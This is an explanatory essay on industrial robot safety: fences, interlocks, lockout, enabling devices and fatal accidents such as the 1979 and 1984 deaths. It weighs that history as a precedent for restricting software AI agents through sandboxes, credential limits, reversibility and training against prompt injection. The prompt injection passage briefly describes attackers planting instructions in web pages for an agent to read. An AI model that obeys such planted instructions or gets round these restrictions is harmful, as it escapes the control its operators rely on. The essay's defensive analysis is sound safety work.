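# From fenced to collaborative robots as a precedent for restricting what software agents can do

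## Industrial robots, software agents and three ways to make them safe

Industrial robots are programmable machines, most often jointed arms, that weld, paint, lift and assemble goods in factories. Companies had deployed more than 4.2 million of them by 2023, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). For decades factories kept robots behind fences and fitted the gates with interlocks, which are devices that stop a machine or keep it from starting unless a condition is met, such as the gate being closed. From the 2000s some robots began working in the same space as people, under limits on speed, distance and force.

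Software agents are AI models that use tools to take many steps towards a goal without a person dictating each one. Some now have access to live systems such as company databases and web servers. Their developers must decide how much an agent should be able to do, and what must be in place before anyone lets it do more. Robot engineers have worked on a similar problem for more than half a century, so their history is a possible precedent. How well it applies depends on how each kind of system works and where its dangers arise.

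### The parts of an industrial robot

*Manipulating industrial robots* (ISO, 1992), the first edition of the international safety standard for robots, defined an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multi-purpose machine with several degrees of freedom. "Reprogrammable" means that the robot's motions can be changed without physically altering the machine.

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors at the US workplace-safety regulator, lists four main components of an industrial robot. The manipulator, or arm, is a chain of links and powered joints. The end-effector is the tool at the end of the arm, such as a gripper, welding torch or drill. The controller is the computer that reads the robot's sensors and sends commands to its motors. The teach pendant is a portable control unit that a trained worker uses to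 set the robot up for a job.

The instructions for that job make up the task program. Workers created most early programs by teach-and-repeat, a technique described in OSHA's *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987). The worker uses the pendant to move the arm through the job in small steps, the controller stores them, and the robot repeats them in production. The worker often has to stand within the arm's reach while teaching, so the US standard of the time recommended a top speed of 250 millimetres a second during these sessions.

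A new robot cannot do useful work on its own. A firm called an integrator turns it into a working installation by adding a tool, conveyors, clamps and guards (physical barriers between people and a hazard). Much of the danger arises at this stage. OSHA warns that even robots with a payload of 3 kilograms, which look harmless, can be used in very dangerous applications. A small arm holding a blade is one example.

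Early robots were dangerous partly because of how they moved. ISO noted in 1992 that robots make high-energy movements through a large volume beyond their base, and that people find it hard to predict when the arm will move and along what path. A worker can learn where not to put a hand in a stamping press, because it closes on the same spot every time. But a robot may stand still while it waits for a signal from a conveyor, then swing through a space someone has just entered.

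Many of these robots also had no way to detect a person. In *OUTPUT*, an account of choreographing a dance with an industrial arm, Cuan (2021) explains that several historic and current models lack the sensors or software to register contact because their work does not require it, so factories cage them. The first robot-related death in the United States, in 1979, illustrates the danger. According to Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, an arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck a worker and kept working, and nobody found the victim for another 30 minutes.

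### The parts of a software agent

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. Engineers also call this software a harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the layer through which a language model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, tracks its state and affects things outside itself.

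A language model can only propose actions, because on its own it only produces text. The harness sends it the task and a description of the available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and the input for it, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the job is finished or it reaches a limit. Typical tools include a web search, a database connection, a file system and an interpreter that runs whatever code the model writes.

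Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of authority. They matter as much as the tools do, because a database tool that can only look up customer records when given a read-only key can delete every record in the table when given an administrator's key.

How dangerous an agent is depends on its installation, as with a robot. *Trustworthy agents*, by Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, attributes an agent's behaviour to four layers working together: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. An attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. The same agent can also reach different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone, and the stakes differ too.

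A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach, though some sandboxes are stronger than others. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* contrasts two layouts. In the older one, the agent and the code it executes share a container with the user's credentials. In the newer one, the harness runs separately from the sandbox where the code executes, and the credentials stay outside the sandbox, so faulty or malicious code cannot reach them.

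One part of the robot has no counterpart in most agents. A task program exists before the robot starts work, so an engineer can read it, run it slowly and see where the arm goes. An agent's steps come into being one at a time, as the model responds to whatever the previous step returned. (Some newer robots have learned controllers, trained models that choose the movements in place of a written program, and these are closer to software agents in this respect.)

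### Action space and three ways to make an acting system safe

The action space of a machine or program is the set of all actions it can take. For a robot arm, this means every movement its joints and motors allow and everything its tool can do. For a software agent, it means every request its tools will carry out with the agent's credentials. Both normally use a small part of their action space.

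Which part they use depends on what AI researchers call a policy. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, defines it as the behaviour that gives, for any situation, the probability of each possible action. Action space and policy together allow a compact statement of the safety problem. Write A for the action space, π(a|s) for the probability that the system takes action a in situation s, and h(a,s) for the harm that results. Then:

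expected harm in situation s = the sum, over every action a in A, of π(a|s) × h(a,s)

There are three things in this expression that a designer can change, and each corresponds to a way of making the system safer.

The designer can remove actions from A by restricting what the system can reach. A steel stop on a robot's base joint keeps the arm from swinging into an aisle, even if the task program commands that movement. An agent in a sandbox with no network connection and no credentials for the customer database cannot delete customer records, whatever text the model produces. A fence has a similar effect, but it keeps people out of the arm's reach instead of limiting the arm's movements.

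Limiting the harm that any action can do caps h without changing A. With robots this mostly means limiting mass and speed, since kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. A moving mass of 100 kilograms carries 200 joules at 2 metres a second and about 3 joules at a quarter of a metre a second. With software the usual method is to make actions reversible. NIST asked how far developers have got with "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of an agent's unwanted actions. If a storage system keeps every earlier version of a file, a user can undo a mistaken deletion in a few minutes. Nobody can undo a sent email or a leaked password in this way, so the method covers some of an agent's actions much better than others.

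Finally, the designer can shape how the system chooses, which changes π. A robot programmer can route the arm behind the workpiece instead of across the operator's station. An AI developer can train a model to disregard prompt injections, instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or document for the agent to read. NIST classifies such training as a model-level control. The harmful action remains possible, but the designer hopes to make it rare.

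How rare a harmful mistake has to be depends on how much the agent is used. Suppose an agent wipes a live database by mistake in one task out of 100,000. At 1,000 tasks a day, a company should expect to lose its database about once every 100 days. Removing the agent's permission to delete prevents this for as long as the permission system works. A good backup makes each loss much less damaging but no less frequent.

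Some measures fit under more than one heading. A permission prompt, for example, blocks an agent's action until a person approves it, but its value depends on how carefully people read the requests.

### The order of preference in machine safety

Machine designers have a settled view about which kinds of measure to try first. It appears in ISO 12100, the general standard for the safety of machinery. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of that standard, sets out a three-step method that designers must apply in sequence:

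1. Inherently safe design: remove the hazard, or reduce the risk, through the features of the machine itself.
2. Safeguarding: where design cannot do enough, add guards and protective devices, along with complementary measures such as emergency stops.
3. Information for use: describe the remaining risks to users through instructions, warnings and training requirements.

The revision was still a draft in July 2026, when DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, invited comments until mid-September. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) already gave the reasoning behind the order of the steps in almost the same words. Measures built into a machine tend to keep working, but experience shows that even well-designed safeguards fail or people defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. ISO therefore does not accept information for users as a substitute for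 the first two steps. Similarly, OSHA ruled in 1987 that lights and sirens around a robot could supplement safeguards but did not count as safeguards themselves.

OSHA points out that the order also places the requirements mainly on the manufacturer and the integrator, and only then on the employer.

The three steps do not correspond one-to-one to the three ways of making an acting system safe. Limiting force, mass or speed counts as inherently safe design, the most preferred step. A fence is a safeguard, which comes second. Factories relied on fences because a robot too weak to hurt anyone was also too weak for most of the work. In its 1992 standard, ISO asked engineers to try to make the robot system safe by design first, provided that performance stayed acceptable, and to use safeguarding where this was not possible. A robot light and weak enough to touch a person without injury therefore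 relies on a more preferred step than a fenced robot does, although removing the fence may look like a relaxation.

The order has no separate step for shaping how a machine chooses. The 2025 draft does add a reference to the "self-evolving behaviour" of applied AI, but in the clause on identifying hazards, as something to guard against. ISO also defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and the draft leaves out damage to property, although a note adds that the same process can work equally well for other kinds of risk. Most of what a software agent could ruin today is data, money or a running service. Applying the order to agents therefore means following the suggestion in that note, without the decades of accident experience that support the order for machines.

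ISO 12100 covers machines of every kind. Robots also have standards of their own, which take precedence where the two conflict, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain. The main dates are these:

- 1961: the first robot in a car plant starts work, taking parts out of a die-casting machine.
- 1986: the United States gets a national robot safety standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06.
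- 1992: ISO publishes the first edition of ISO 10218.
- 2006: ISO 10218-1 sets requirements for the robot itself.
- 2011: ISO 10218-2 adds requirements for integration, alongside a revised Part 1.
- 2016: ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, sets limits on force, pressure and speed for people and robots working together.
- 2025: revised editions of both parts take in material from ISO/TS 15066, add cybersecurity, and speak of collaborative applications where people used to speak of collaborative robots.

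The first American robot safety standard came twenty-five years after the first robot in a car plant, and ISO published its limits for contact between robots and people thirty years after that.

### What an argument from precedent has to show

In its questions about securing agents, NIST asked whether practices or findings from fields outside AI and cybersecurity might help. Robot safety is a natural candidate, but a resemblance between robots and software agents isn't enough to justify using the same approach. The argument would have to show, roughly, that engineers' way of controlling robots worked, that it worked because of certain features of robots and factories, and that software agents and the systems around them share those features. If so, the same approach, suitably adapted, should work for software agents.

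The main difficulty in using industrial robots as a precedent is showing that software agents share the features that made the robots safe. Nobody can test that claim until someone has identified those features. Robots are made of steel and agents of code, but this difference weakens the comparison only if the steel contributed to safety. The fact that people call both autonomous does not support the comparison.

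The draft of ISO 12100, a machine safety standard, restricts a stricter version of this argument, in which a designer compares the risks of one machine with those of a similar machine. The designer may do this only if the similar machine meets its own specific standard and the two are comparable in intended use, foreseeable misuse, design, hazards, technical specifications and conditions of use. Even then, the designer must carry out a full risk assessment. ISO gives the example of two band saws, one for meat and one for wood. Both are the same type of machine, but the designer must still assess the risks that come with the different material.

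A software agent and a robot arm would fail this test, which is for judging the risk of one machine by that of another. The precedent needs only the weaker claim that a method of control carries over. Several features of the robot case could explain why the methods worked there. A robot injures people mostly by touching them, so keeping people at a distance protects them. Engineers can measure an arm's speed and force and find out how much of each a human body tolerates. The arm repeats a program that someone has already watched it run. Each feature needs to be checked separately for software agents, because an agent might share one and lack the others.

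A clean record so far would not show that software agents pose little risk. ISO cautions designers not to presume that risk is low because there have been few accidents or none, and software agents have had access to live systems for only a few years.

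## How fences and interlocks restricted where robots could act

Keeping people away from a robot takes two kinds of equipment. Limits on the robot's joints confine the arm to a known part of the factory floor, and fences, gates and sensors keep people out of that part while the arm is moving. By the late 1980s the United States had a national standard covering both, and OSHA had published guidelines on which safeguards to accept.

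### The four spaces of a robot cell

A robot cell is a robot together with its tool, the machines it serves and the guards around them. Engineers who plan one distinguish four spaces. ISO (2025), in a draft of its robotics vocabulary, defines them roughly as follows:

- Maximum space: everything that the moving parts of the robot, its tool and its workpiece can sweep through.
- Restricted space: the part of the maximum space that limiting devices allow the robot to reach.
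- Operating space: the part of the restricted space that the robot uses while it carries out its task program.
- Safeguarded space: the space in which safeguards are active, often the area inside a fence.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 introduced the term "protected space", as Hartmann and colleagues note, but most texts still use "safeguarded space". ISO also defines a smaller "working space", which covers only the reach of the robot's wrist. A fence built just outside the working space would be too close, because the tool and workpiece extend beyond the wrist.

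Suppose a robot moves castings from a conveyor to a press a quarter turn away. The arm, gripper and casting together reach 2.5 metres from the base, which can turn full circle. To keep the arm from swinging behind the base, the integrator fits a switch that trips when the arm has turned 80 degrees to either side of straight ahead. The brakes need up to 10 more degrees to stop the loaded arm, so it can reach 90 degrees on each side. The restricted space includes those last 10 degrees. OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, an older manual based on the 1992 US standard, places the boundary at the furthest point the robot can reach after the limiting device has acted.

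The integrator then puts up a rectangular fence, half a metre beyond the arm's reach at the front and sides and one metre behind the base.

| Space | In the example cell | Floor area |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Full disc around the base | 20 m² |
| Restricted | Half disc in front of the base | 10 m² |
| Operating | Quarter disc between conveyor and press | 5 m² |
| Safeguarded | Fenced rectangle, 6 m by 4 m | 24 m² |

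The operating space lies inside the restricted space, which lies inside the maximum space. The safeguarded space surrounds the restricted space but not the whole maximum space. The rear fence is only one metre behind the base, so its position is safe only while the limit switch works. If the switch failed, the arm could reach 2.5 metres behind the base. Without a limit, the fence would have to enclose the arm's full disc in a square of 36 square metres, so the switch saves a third of that area.

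OSHA warns that the restricted spaces of two robots in neighbouring cells can overlap, so one robot could hit a worker who is attending to the other.

### What keeps the arm within its limits

The simplest limiting device is a mechanical stop, such as a block of steel that a joint cannot turn past. In 1987 OSHA asked for stops that would limit the robot's motion at its rated load and maximum speed. A stop that holds an empty arm moving slowly might not hold a loaded one moving fast.

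An electro-mechanical limit uses a switch, as in the example cell. It is easier to adjust than a block of steel, but it depends on the switch, the wiring and the brakes all working. Any joint limit can remove only certain shapes from the robot's reach. A limit on the base joint removes a wedge of floor, and one on the shoulder or elbow reduces height or reach, so joint limits alone cannot exclude a walkway that crosses one corner of the cell.

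In the simplest robots, mechanical stops and limit switches also controlled ordinary movements. OSHA calls these robots "nonservo" because they have no sensors feeding back the position of each joint. Most later robots have this feedback, so the task program can stop the arm anywhere, and the limiting device acts only when the arm has moved too far. For that reason, the older manual defines a limiting device as independent of both the task program and the control program, the built-in software that determines what the robot can do.

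The definition in ISO's 2025 draft does not include independence. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of the current ISO 10218-1, has clauses on software-based limits, dynamic limiting and the two older kinds. Software limits need their own safeguards against faults.

### The safeguards in OSHA's 1987 guidelines

The first US robot safety standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06-1986, covered the construction, installation, safeguarding, maintenance, testing and start-up of robots, and the training of people who worked on them. The robot industry's trade association developed it, according to its president's statement in EHS Today's *OSHA, Trade Group Update Safety Guide for Working with Robots*. OSHA told its inspectors in 1987 that they could use the standard to evaluate robots, and it issued shorter guidelines of its own.

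The guidelines base the choice of safeguards on an analysis of the particular robot and its job. This analysis covers programming, repairs, human error and possible malfunctions. The guidelines also describe three kinds of barrier.

A fixed barrier is a fence that nobody can remove without tools. It must prevent access through, over, under or around it. It must also leave enough room for a worker between the fence and the farthest point that the robot, or a part held in its gripper, can reach. This clearance reduces the danger of the arm crushing someone against the fence.

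An interlocked barrier also encloses the robot, but it has gates, and opening any of them stops the robot. It suits a cell that people have to enter regularly, for example to clear jams.

An awareness barrier is a low railing or a hanging chain. It keeps people from wandering in, but anyone can climb over or duck under it. OSHA accepted it only where the analysis found minimal hazard and a proper fence was not feasible.

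Presence-sensing devices detect people instead of blocking them. In 1987 the common ones were pressure mats, which register a footstep, and light curtains, which detect a body interrupting rows of light beams. OSHA wanted these devices to stop all robot motion if any part of a person entered the zone. It advised against detectors that used ultrasound, radio, lasers or television cameras unless a specific analysis showed they were acceptable, because laboratories were still testing their reliability. The current OSHA manual lists safety scanners and safety vision systems among the ordinary safeguards.

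OSHA also covered emergency braking, which limits how far a robot travels once something has triggered a stop.

Warning lights and sirens could only supplement these measures, because they leave the arm moving and rely on people to notice the signal, understand it and get out of the way. OSHA's examples of accidents suggest that warnings are also of little use to workers who already know the robot is running. One worker took the cover off a running assembly robot to retrieve a fallen part, and the drive train caught the worker's hand. Another reached for a part without switching the robot off. Both presumably knew that the machine was running.

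### What happens when someone opens the gate

An interlocked gate lets people into the cell on condition that automatic operation has stopped. In the example cell, clearing a jam would go like this:

1. A worker opens the gate, and a switch on the gate changes state.
2. The control system stops the robot and the machinery around it, including the conveyor and the press. ISO's term is a protective stop: motion ceases, but the controller keeps its place in the program.
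3. The worker goes in and clears the jam. Automatic operation cannot start while the gate is open. For a repair, the worker also locks the robot's circuit breaker in the "off" position.
4. The worker comes out and closes the gate. Nothing moves yet.
5. The worker operates a control switch outside the barrier, and automatic operation resumes.

Closing the gate must not be enough to restart the robot, because the gate could swing shut, or a colleague could close it, with someone still inside. OSHA describes an accident in which a robot restarted automatically and struck a service worker. The worker was cleaning the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode, and once the reflector was clean, the sensor gave the signal to resume. Under the 1987 guidelines, the robot also must not restart merely because power returns after an outage.

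A person still has to check that the cell is empty before restarting the robot, because the gate switch only detects whether the gate is closed. OSHA wanted the main control panel outside the robot's reach but in sight of the robot, which lets whoever restarts it look first. This works less well in a large cell where machinery blocks the view.

### Fail-safe design and the danger of cutting power

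Gate switches and sensors eventually break. OSHA asked for presence-sensing devices to be fail-safe, meaning that a fault either leaves the device working or puts it into a state that cannot cause an accident.

The same principle applies to the wiring of a gate. Suppose the gate switch passes a current while the gate is closed, and the controller allows automatic operation only while it receives that current. A cut wire or a loose plug then stops the robot, just as opening the gate does. If the switch instead sent a current only when the gate opened, a cut wire would let the robot keep running with the gate open, and the fault might go unnoticed until someone walked in.

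Fail-safe wiring causes some unnecessary stops, and it does not protect against every fault. Switch contacts can stick together and keep passing current after the gate has opened. A second switch on the same gate can reveal this fault because the two signals will differ. OSHA recommended redundancy and backup systems, particularly for robots that could create serious hazards.

Stopping the robot safely also takes more than switching it off. The motors hold the arm up as well as move it, so a loss of power can let the arm drop or fling the workpiece. A gripper that holds parts by suction can release them when its vacuum fails. A moving arm's inertia keeps it going after the motors stop driving it.

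If the arm slows at a steady rate *a* from a speed *v*, it travels v² / 2a before it stops. Suppose the tip of the example arm is moving at 2 metres a second. Brakes that slow it by 5 metres a second every second stop it in 0.4 metres, or about 9 degrees of turn. If friction alone slowed it by 1 metre a second every second, it would coast for 2 metres, or about 46 degrees. An arm that began coasting at the 80-degree switch would go through the fence behind the base.

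OSHA therefore called for dynamic braking, which counteracts the arm's inertia, rather than just cutting the power. Under the definition in the older OSHA manual, an emergency stop must both remove drive power from the motors and bring all moving parts to a halt. According to the manual, electric robots can be stopped faster and more safely than hydraulic or pneumatic ones.

A robot can hold stored energy after it stops. In one accident that OSHA reported in 1987, an operator troubleshooting a metal-plating robot moved its arm, which triggered the emergency stop. The stop delayed the release of air from a storage device. When the operator activated the return mode, the arm jumped and jammed the operator's thumb against a structural member. The *OSH Technical Reference* (1993), a guide from the US Department of Energy's Office of Environment, Safety, and Health, required a way to control the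 release of stored energy and a way to shut off power from outside the restricted space. OSHA also wanted people to be able to move each joint by hand without drive power, which would help them free someone trapped by a stopped arm.

### The death of Robert Williams

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford worker, died in January 1979 at the company's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant had a five-storey storage system that Unit Handling Systems, a division of Litton, had built for Ford. One-ton carts with mechanical arms ran through the racks, moving castings on and off the shelves. Williams climbed into the racks while the carts could still move, and one struck and killed him.

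Accounts of Williams's death differ. The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press report, gives the date as 25 January. It cites testimony that Williams had been asked to fetch parts by hand because the machine seemed to be giving wrong counts of its stock. The family's lawyers also said the machine had been working too slowly, the only reason given in Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987) gives the date as 26 January and states that Williams had gone to the third level to investigate a malfunction. The newspaper reported that an arm hit Williams in the head, but the court wrote that a transfer vehicle crushed him from behind.

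Williams's family said that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. Litton disputed this in court, saying that it had supplied a lockout system and that Ford had let Williams in while the lockout was off and without the training Litton provided. In both accounts, nothing stopped the carts when a person entered. The lockout Litton described made the racks safe only if someone remembered to use it. An interlocked gate at the entrance would have stopped the carts as soon as Williams opened it.

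In August 1983 a jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of implied warranty and awarded the family $10 million. Newspapers reported $15 million the following January. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) gives the award as $10 million and adds that Litton "settled for less". Litton did not admit negligence in the settlement.

Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had agreed to train its workers and keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such damages and the family's case concerned Litton's own fault. A manufacturer that relied on its customer to keep people out could therefore still have to pay when the customer failed.

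Whether this was a robot accident depends on the definition. The older OSHA manual excludes automatic storage and retrieval systems from its chapter on industrial robots. The case still illustrates the hazard that fences address, because a heavy automatic machine shared a space with someone it could not detect.

### Why a fence works with any task program

A robot can hit a person only if both are in the same place at the same time. Fences separate them in space and interlocked gates in time. Neither depends on the commands in the arm's task program.

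The main strength of the fence is that its position does not depend on the robot's program. To decide where to put it, an engineer needs to know the length of the arm, the size of the tool and workpiece, the position of the limits, and the stopping distance at full load and speed. Changing the program does not alter any of these, so the engineer can fence a robot before anyone has written its program, and the fence will still be in the right place after a programmer rewrites it.

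The same applies when the program or the controller goes wrong. OSHA warns that a robot with several stored programs can call the wrong one and move at an unexpected speed or to an unexpected position. In one accident that OSHA listed in 1987, a welding robot malfunctioned and its arm flung a worker against another machine. A person standing outside a sound fence, beyond the arm's restricted space, would be out of reach whatever caused the fault.

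How well a fence protects people depends on the robot's tool and the fence's construction. A longer tool enlarges the robot's maximum space, so a fence that was far enough away for a small gripper may be too close for a large one. A wire fence that keeps people out may not stop a part that flies out when a gripper fails. An engineer has to check for both problems, but can do so without reading the robot's program.

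A fence restricts people, and OSHA wanted employers to support it with rules about who could enter. Employers were to have a written policy naming the employees authorised to work with robots, and to let only programmers within the robot's reach during teaching. This kind of safeguard works only if people can be kept away and the machine's reach is known.

### What fences cost

The example cell takes up 24 square metres of floor for a task that uses 5. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because the arm needs room to stop and people need room to stand clear of it. But a factory pays for the extra space with every robot it installs.

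Fences also reduce the advantage of a robot that workers can reprogram. If a new job requires a different layout, someone has to move the fence and gates and perhaps change the joint limits. OSHA advises a separate risk assessment even for identical robots in the same plant, since one might stand beside a wall and another beside a walkway. A small manufacturer that changes products every few weeks would have to do this work far more often than a car plant that makes the same weld for years.

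Fences restrict robots most by ruling out some kinds of work. OSHA suggests asking whether a person and a robot must work on the same piece at the same time, or whether the person must touch the robot or its workpiece while it is moving. If either is true, a fenced cell cannot do the job. For instance, a fenced robot could not hold a dashboard in position inside a car and adjust it while a worker fastened the bolts. The factory would have to divide the task into separate stages or leave all of it to people.

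Even when a robot was fully fenced, people sometimes had to work inside the fence. In 1987 OSHA described a new type of employee, the corrective maintenance worker, who adjusted speeds, corrected grips and freed jams. Some work inside the fence, such as teaching the robot its program, required the arm to have power while the worker stood within its reach, where the fence offered no protection.

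## Why people were still hurt inside the fence

Workers go inside the fence to teach the arm, free a jammed part, clean a sensor or make a repair. These jobs count as non-routine access because they suspend the normal separation between people and the robot and put the worker within its reach. They can still be frequent. A worker may clear jams several times in a shift.

In 1987 OSHA cited studies from Sweden and Japan showing that many robot accidents happened during programming, adjustment, testing, cleaning, inspection or repair. Factories had rules for such work, but following them required more of workers than staying outside a closed gate. Workers had to cut off the robot's power if the job allowed it, and otherwise run the arm slowly and under their own control.

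### Cutting off the power

In lockout, a worker disconnects a machine from its energy supply and locks the switch or valve so that nobody can reconnect it. The US rule, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, sets the order of the steps. The worker shuts the machine down, isolates it from its energy sources and attaches the lock. The worker then releases or restrains any stored energy, such as compressed air or the weight of a raised arm, and checks that the machine is isolated before starting the job.

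A stop button acts through the control circuit, which can stop the motors while leaving the supply connected, so pressing it does not count as isolation. The switch on an interlocked gate has the same limitation.

Once the lock is on, it protects a worker inside the cell better than an open gate does, because nobody at the control panel can restart the robot. But while a closed gate protects even a worker who is tired, hurried or new to the plant, lockout works only if that worker carries out the whole procedure at every entry. A worker who expects to free a part in twenty seconds may be tempted to skip it.

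The rule exempts minor servicing during production if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures effectively protect the worker. If a switch cannot be locked, the employer may hang a warning tag on it instead. OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags do not physically restrain the switch and may create a false sense of security.

The rule is also limited to "unexpected" start-ups. In *Secretary of Labor v. General Motors Corporation, Delco Chassis Division* (1995), the commission that reviews OSHA's citations (OSHRC) held that the rule does not apply where employees would expect the machine to start. The government's appeal failed in 1996 (the text is on FindLaw). To service the General Motors machines, an employee had to pass through interlocked gates that switched the machines off, and restarting them took eight to twelve steps. The commission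 reasoned that these steps would alert anyone inside, through signals or the presence of colleagues. Someone inside therefore depended on a warning, which OSHA had refused in 1987 to accept as a safeguard around robots.

Some plants have looked for a method that takes less time but still leaves the worker in control of restarting. OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019), a request for evidence on whether to update the rule, describes one at a Connecticut steel mill. The machine could restart only with a single key, which the workers exposed to the machine controlled, and relays monitored the circuit for faults. In 2016 OSHA accepted this as equal to full lockout for one task, grinding the rolls of a mill stand. The committee behind the US lockout standard had meanwhile recognised that conventional lockout does not suit every job. Some work needs the power on, and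 repeatedly switching an isolating device off and on can add risk.

### Working beside a live robot

To teach a robot with its power on, the programmer puts it into manual mode, which limits its speed to 250 millimetres a second, and holds an enabling device. This is a switch, often built into the teach pendant, that lets the robot move only while someone keeps it pressed to its middle position. Letting go stops the arm, and so does squeezing harder, because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it.

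DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes weaknesses in this arrangement. Older enabling devices have only two positions, so a clenched hand keeps the robot running. Robots built since February 2007 must have the three-position kind, but older robots may still be in use. The programmer normally moves the arm with a second control, called hold-to-run, which need not be fail-safe. If it develops a fault, pressing the enabling device alone can start the arm.

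The enabling device also protects only the person holding it. A colleague on the far side of the arm has no device to release and depends on the programmer to see the danger and react. DGUV therefore asks for additional measures, such as more enabling devices, when anyone else has to be in the danger zone.

The speed limit of 250 millimetres a second is meant to give people time to move, since an arm at that speed takes two seconds to cross half a metre. The figure did not come from tests on people. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) pointed out that nobody had yet determined by experiment what a safe slow speed was. A low speed also reduces the energy of a blow, but not the force that the motors can apply to someone trapped against a fixed object. DGUV recommends an even lower speed where the arm could crush or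 shear. It adds that the European standard lets some robots rely on the enabling device alone, without a fail-safe system to check that the arm is moving slowly.

Programmers sometimes have to see a new program run at full production speed. A second manual mode allows this, even with the guards open. The programmer must hold both controls and stand in a protected position, with at least half a metre between the robot and the fence. An arm travelling at 2 metres a second covers half a metre in a quarter of a second.

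None of this helps a person who walks in while the robot is in automatic mode.

### The die-casting death of 1984

On 21 July 1984 a robot at an American die-casting plant pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel post. The operator died five days later. A team from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research institute, visited the plant the following month and published its findings in the *Fatal Accident Summary Report*. Sanderson and colleagues called it the first publicly documented robot-related death in the United States, although Layne dates the first to 1979.

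The robot took castings out of a die-casting machine, dipped them in a cooling tank and placed them in a trimming press. Each cycle had 27 steps and lasted about a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate partly enclosed the area, leaving a 32-inch (81-centimetre) gap between the gate and the die-casting machine and a 19-inch (48-centimetre) gap between the other end of the rail and the press.

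The operator climbed over or through the rail, or walked through one of the gaps. Neither route involved opening the gate, so the interlock did not stop the robot. Nobody knows why the operator went in, but colleagues suspected it was to clear scrap metal off the floor, because the operator was carrying an air gun. The gun's hose was attached outside the robot's reach but was long enough to clean anywhere inside.

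The operator had 15 years' experience and had finished the robot manufacturer's training course less than three weeks earlier. The course taught operators not to enter while the robot was running. Colleagues had seen the operator do this before and had warned against it.

The rear of the robot pinned the operator against the "safety pole," a post meant to stop the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled on contact but kept pressing against the operator's chest because its controller was still driving it along the programmed path. A worker at the next machine, who could not see the spot, heard air hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. Colleagues tried to move the robot with its teach pendant but failed. The director of manufacturing freed the operator with a pendant from another robot.

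The company then put up a chain-link fence that covered the gaps. NIOSH wrote that the fence made unauthorised entry "impossible". Sanderson and colleagues, reporting the same investigation, wrote that it made entry "more difficult", which is more accurate because people can climb fences.

NIOSH concluded that the major factor "may have been the behavior of the victim", and the training and warnings support this. But its first recommendation was to enclose working robots with fences and interlocked gates instead of rails. The two findings are compatible, because the operator decided to go within reach of the robot and the rail did not stop it from running. The recommendation is more useful for preventing another death. The operator had already broken the rule in front of colleagues, so the plant had evidence that training and warnings were not enough.

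The operator probably did not fully understand the danger either. Sanderson and colleagues found that neither the operator nor the management had recognised that someone could be trapped between the robot's rear end and the pole. The plant had added the pole for safety, but it created the hazard that killed the operator. Sanderson and colleagues recommended that factories stop using such poles. OSHA's current manual for inspectors lists the inadequate barrier and the badly placed pole as possible causes of the accident, but not the operator's behaviour.

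### What the accident counts show

Layne later searched the US census of fatal work injuries for 1992–2017 using words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", read each description to confirm that a robot was involved, and found 41 deaths. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck or otherwise made contact with the worker. Twenty-four of the 41 descriptions mentioned maintenance. Of the 17 that named the task, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

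The count of 24 maintenance cases is a minimum, because some descriptions were too short to mention what the worker was doing. Maintenance appeared in 8 of 19 cases up to 2004 and in 16 of 22 after that, but the descriptions also became more detailed, so the rise may reflect better records. Layne also believes the keyword search missed some deaths.

Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but Lee and colleagues describe these as accidents during abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. Many would count as non-routine access under the definition used here, so the Korean figures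 may conflict less with the American pattern than they first appear to.

In just over half of the Korean cases, a robot crushed or trapped the worker. Another 36% were collisions. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 among the severe injuries reported to OSHA. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Sanders and colleagues concluded that factories need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. A sensor that detects a person standing in a cell may miss a hand reaching in from the side.

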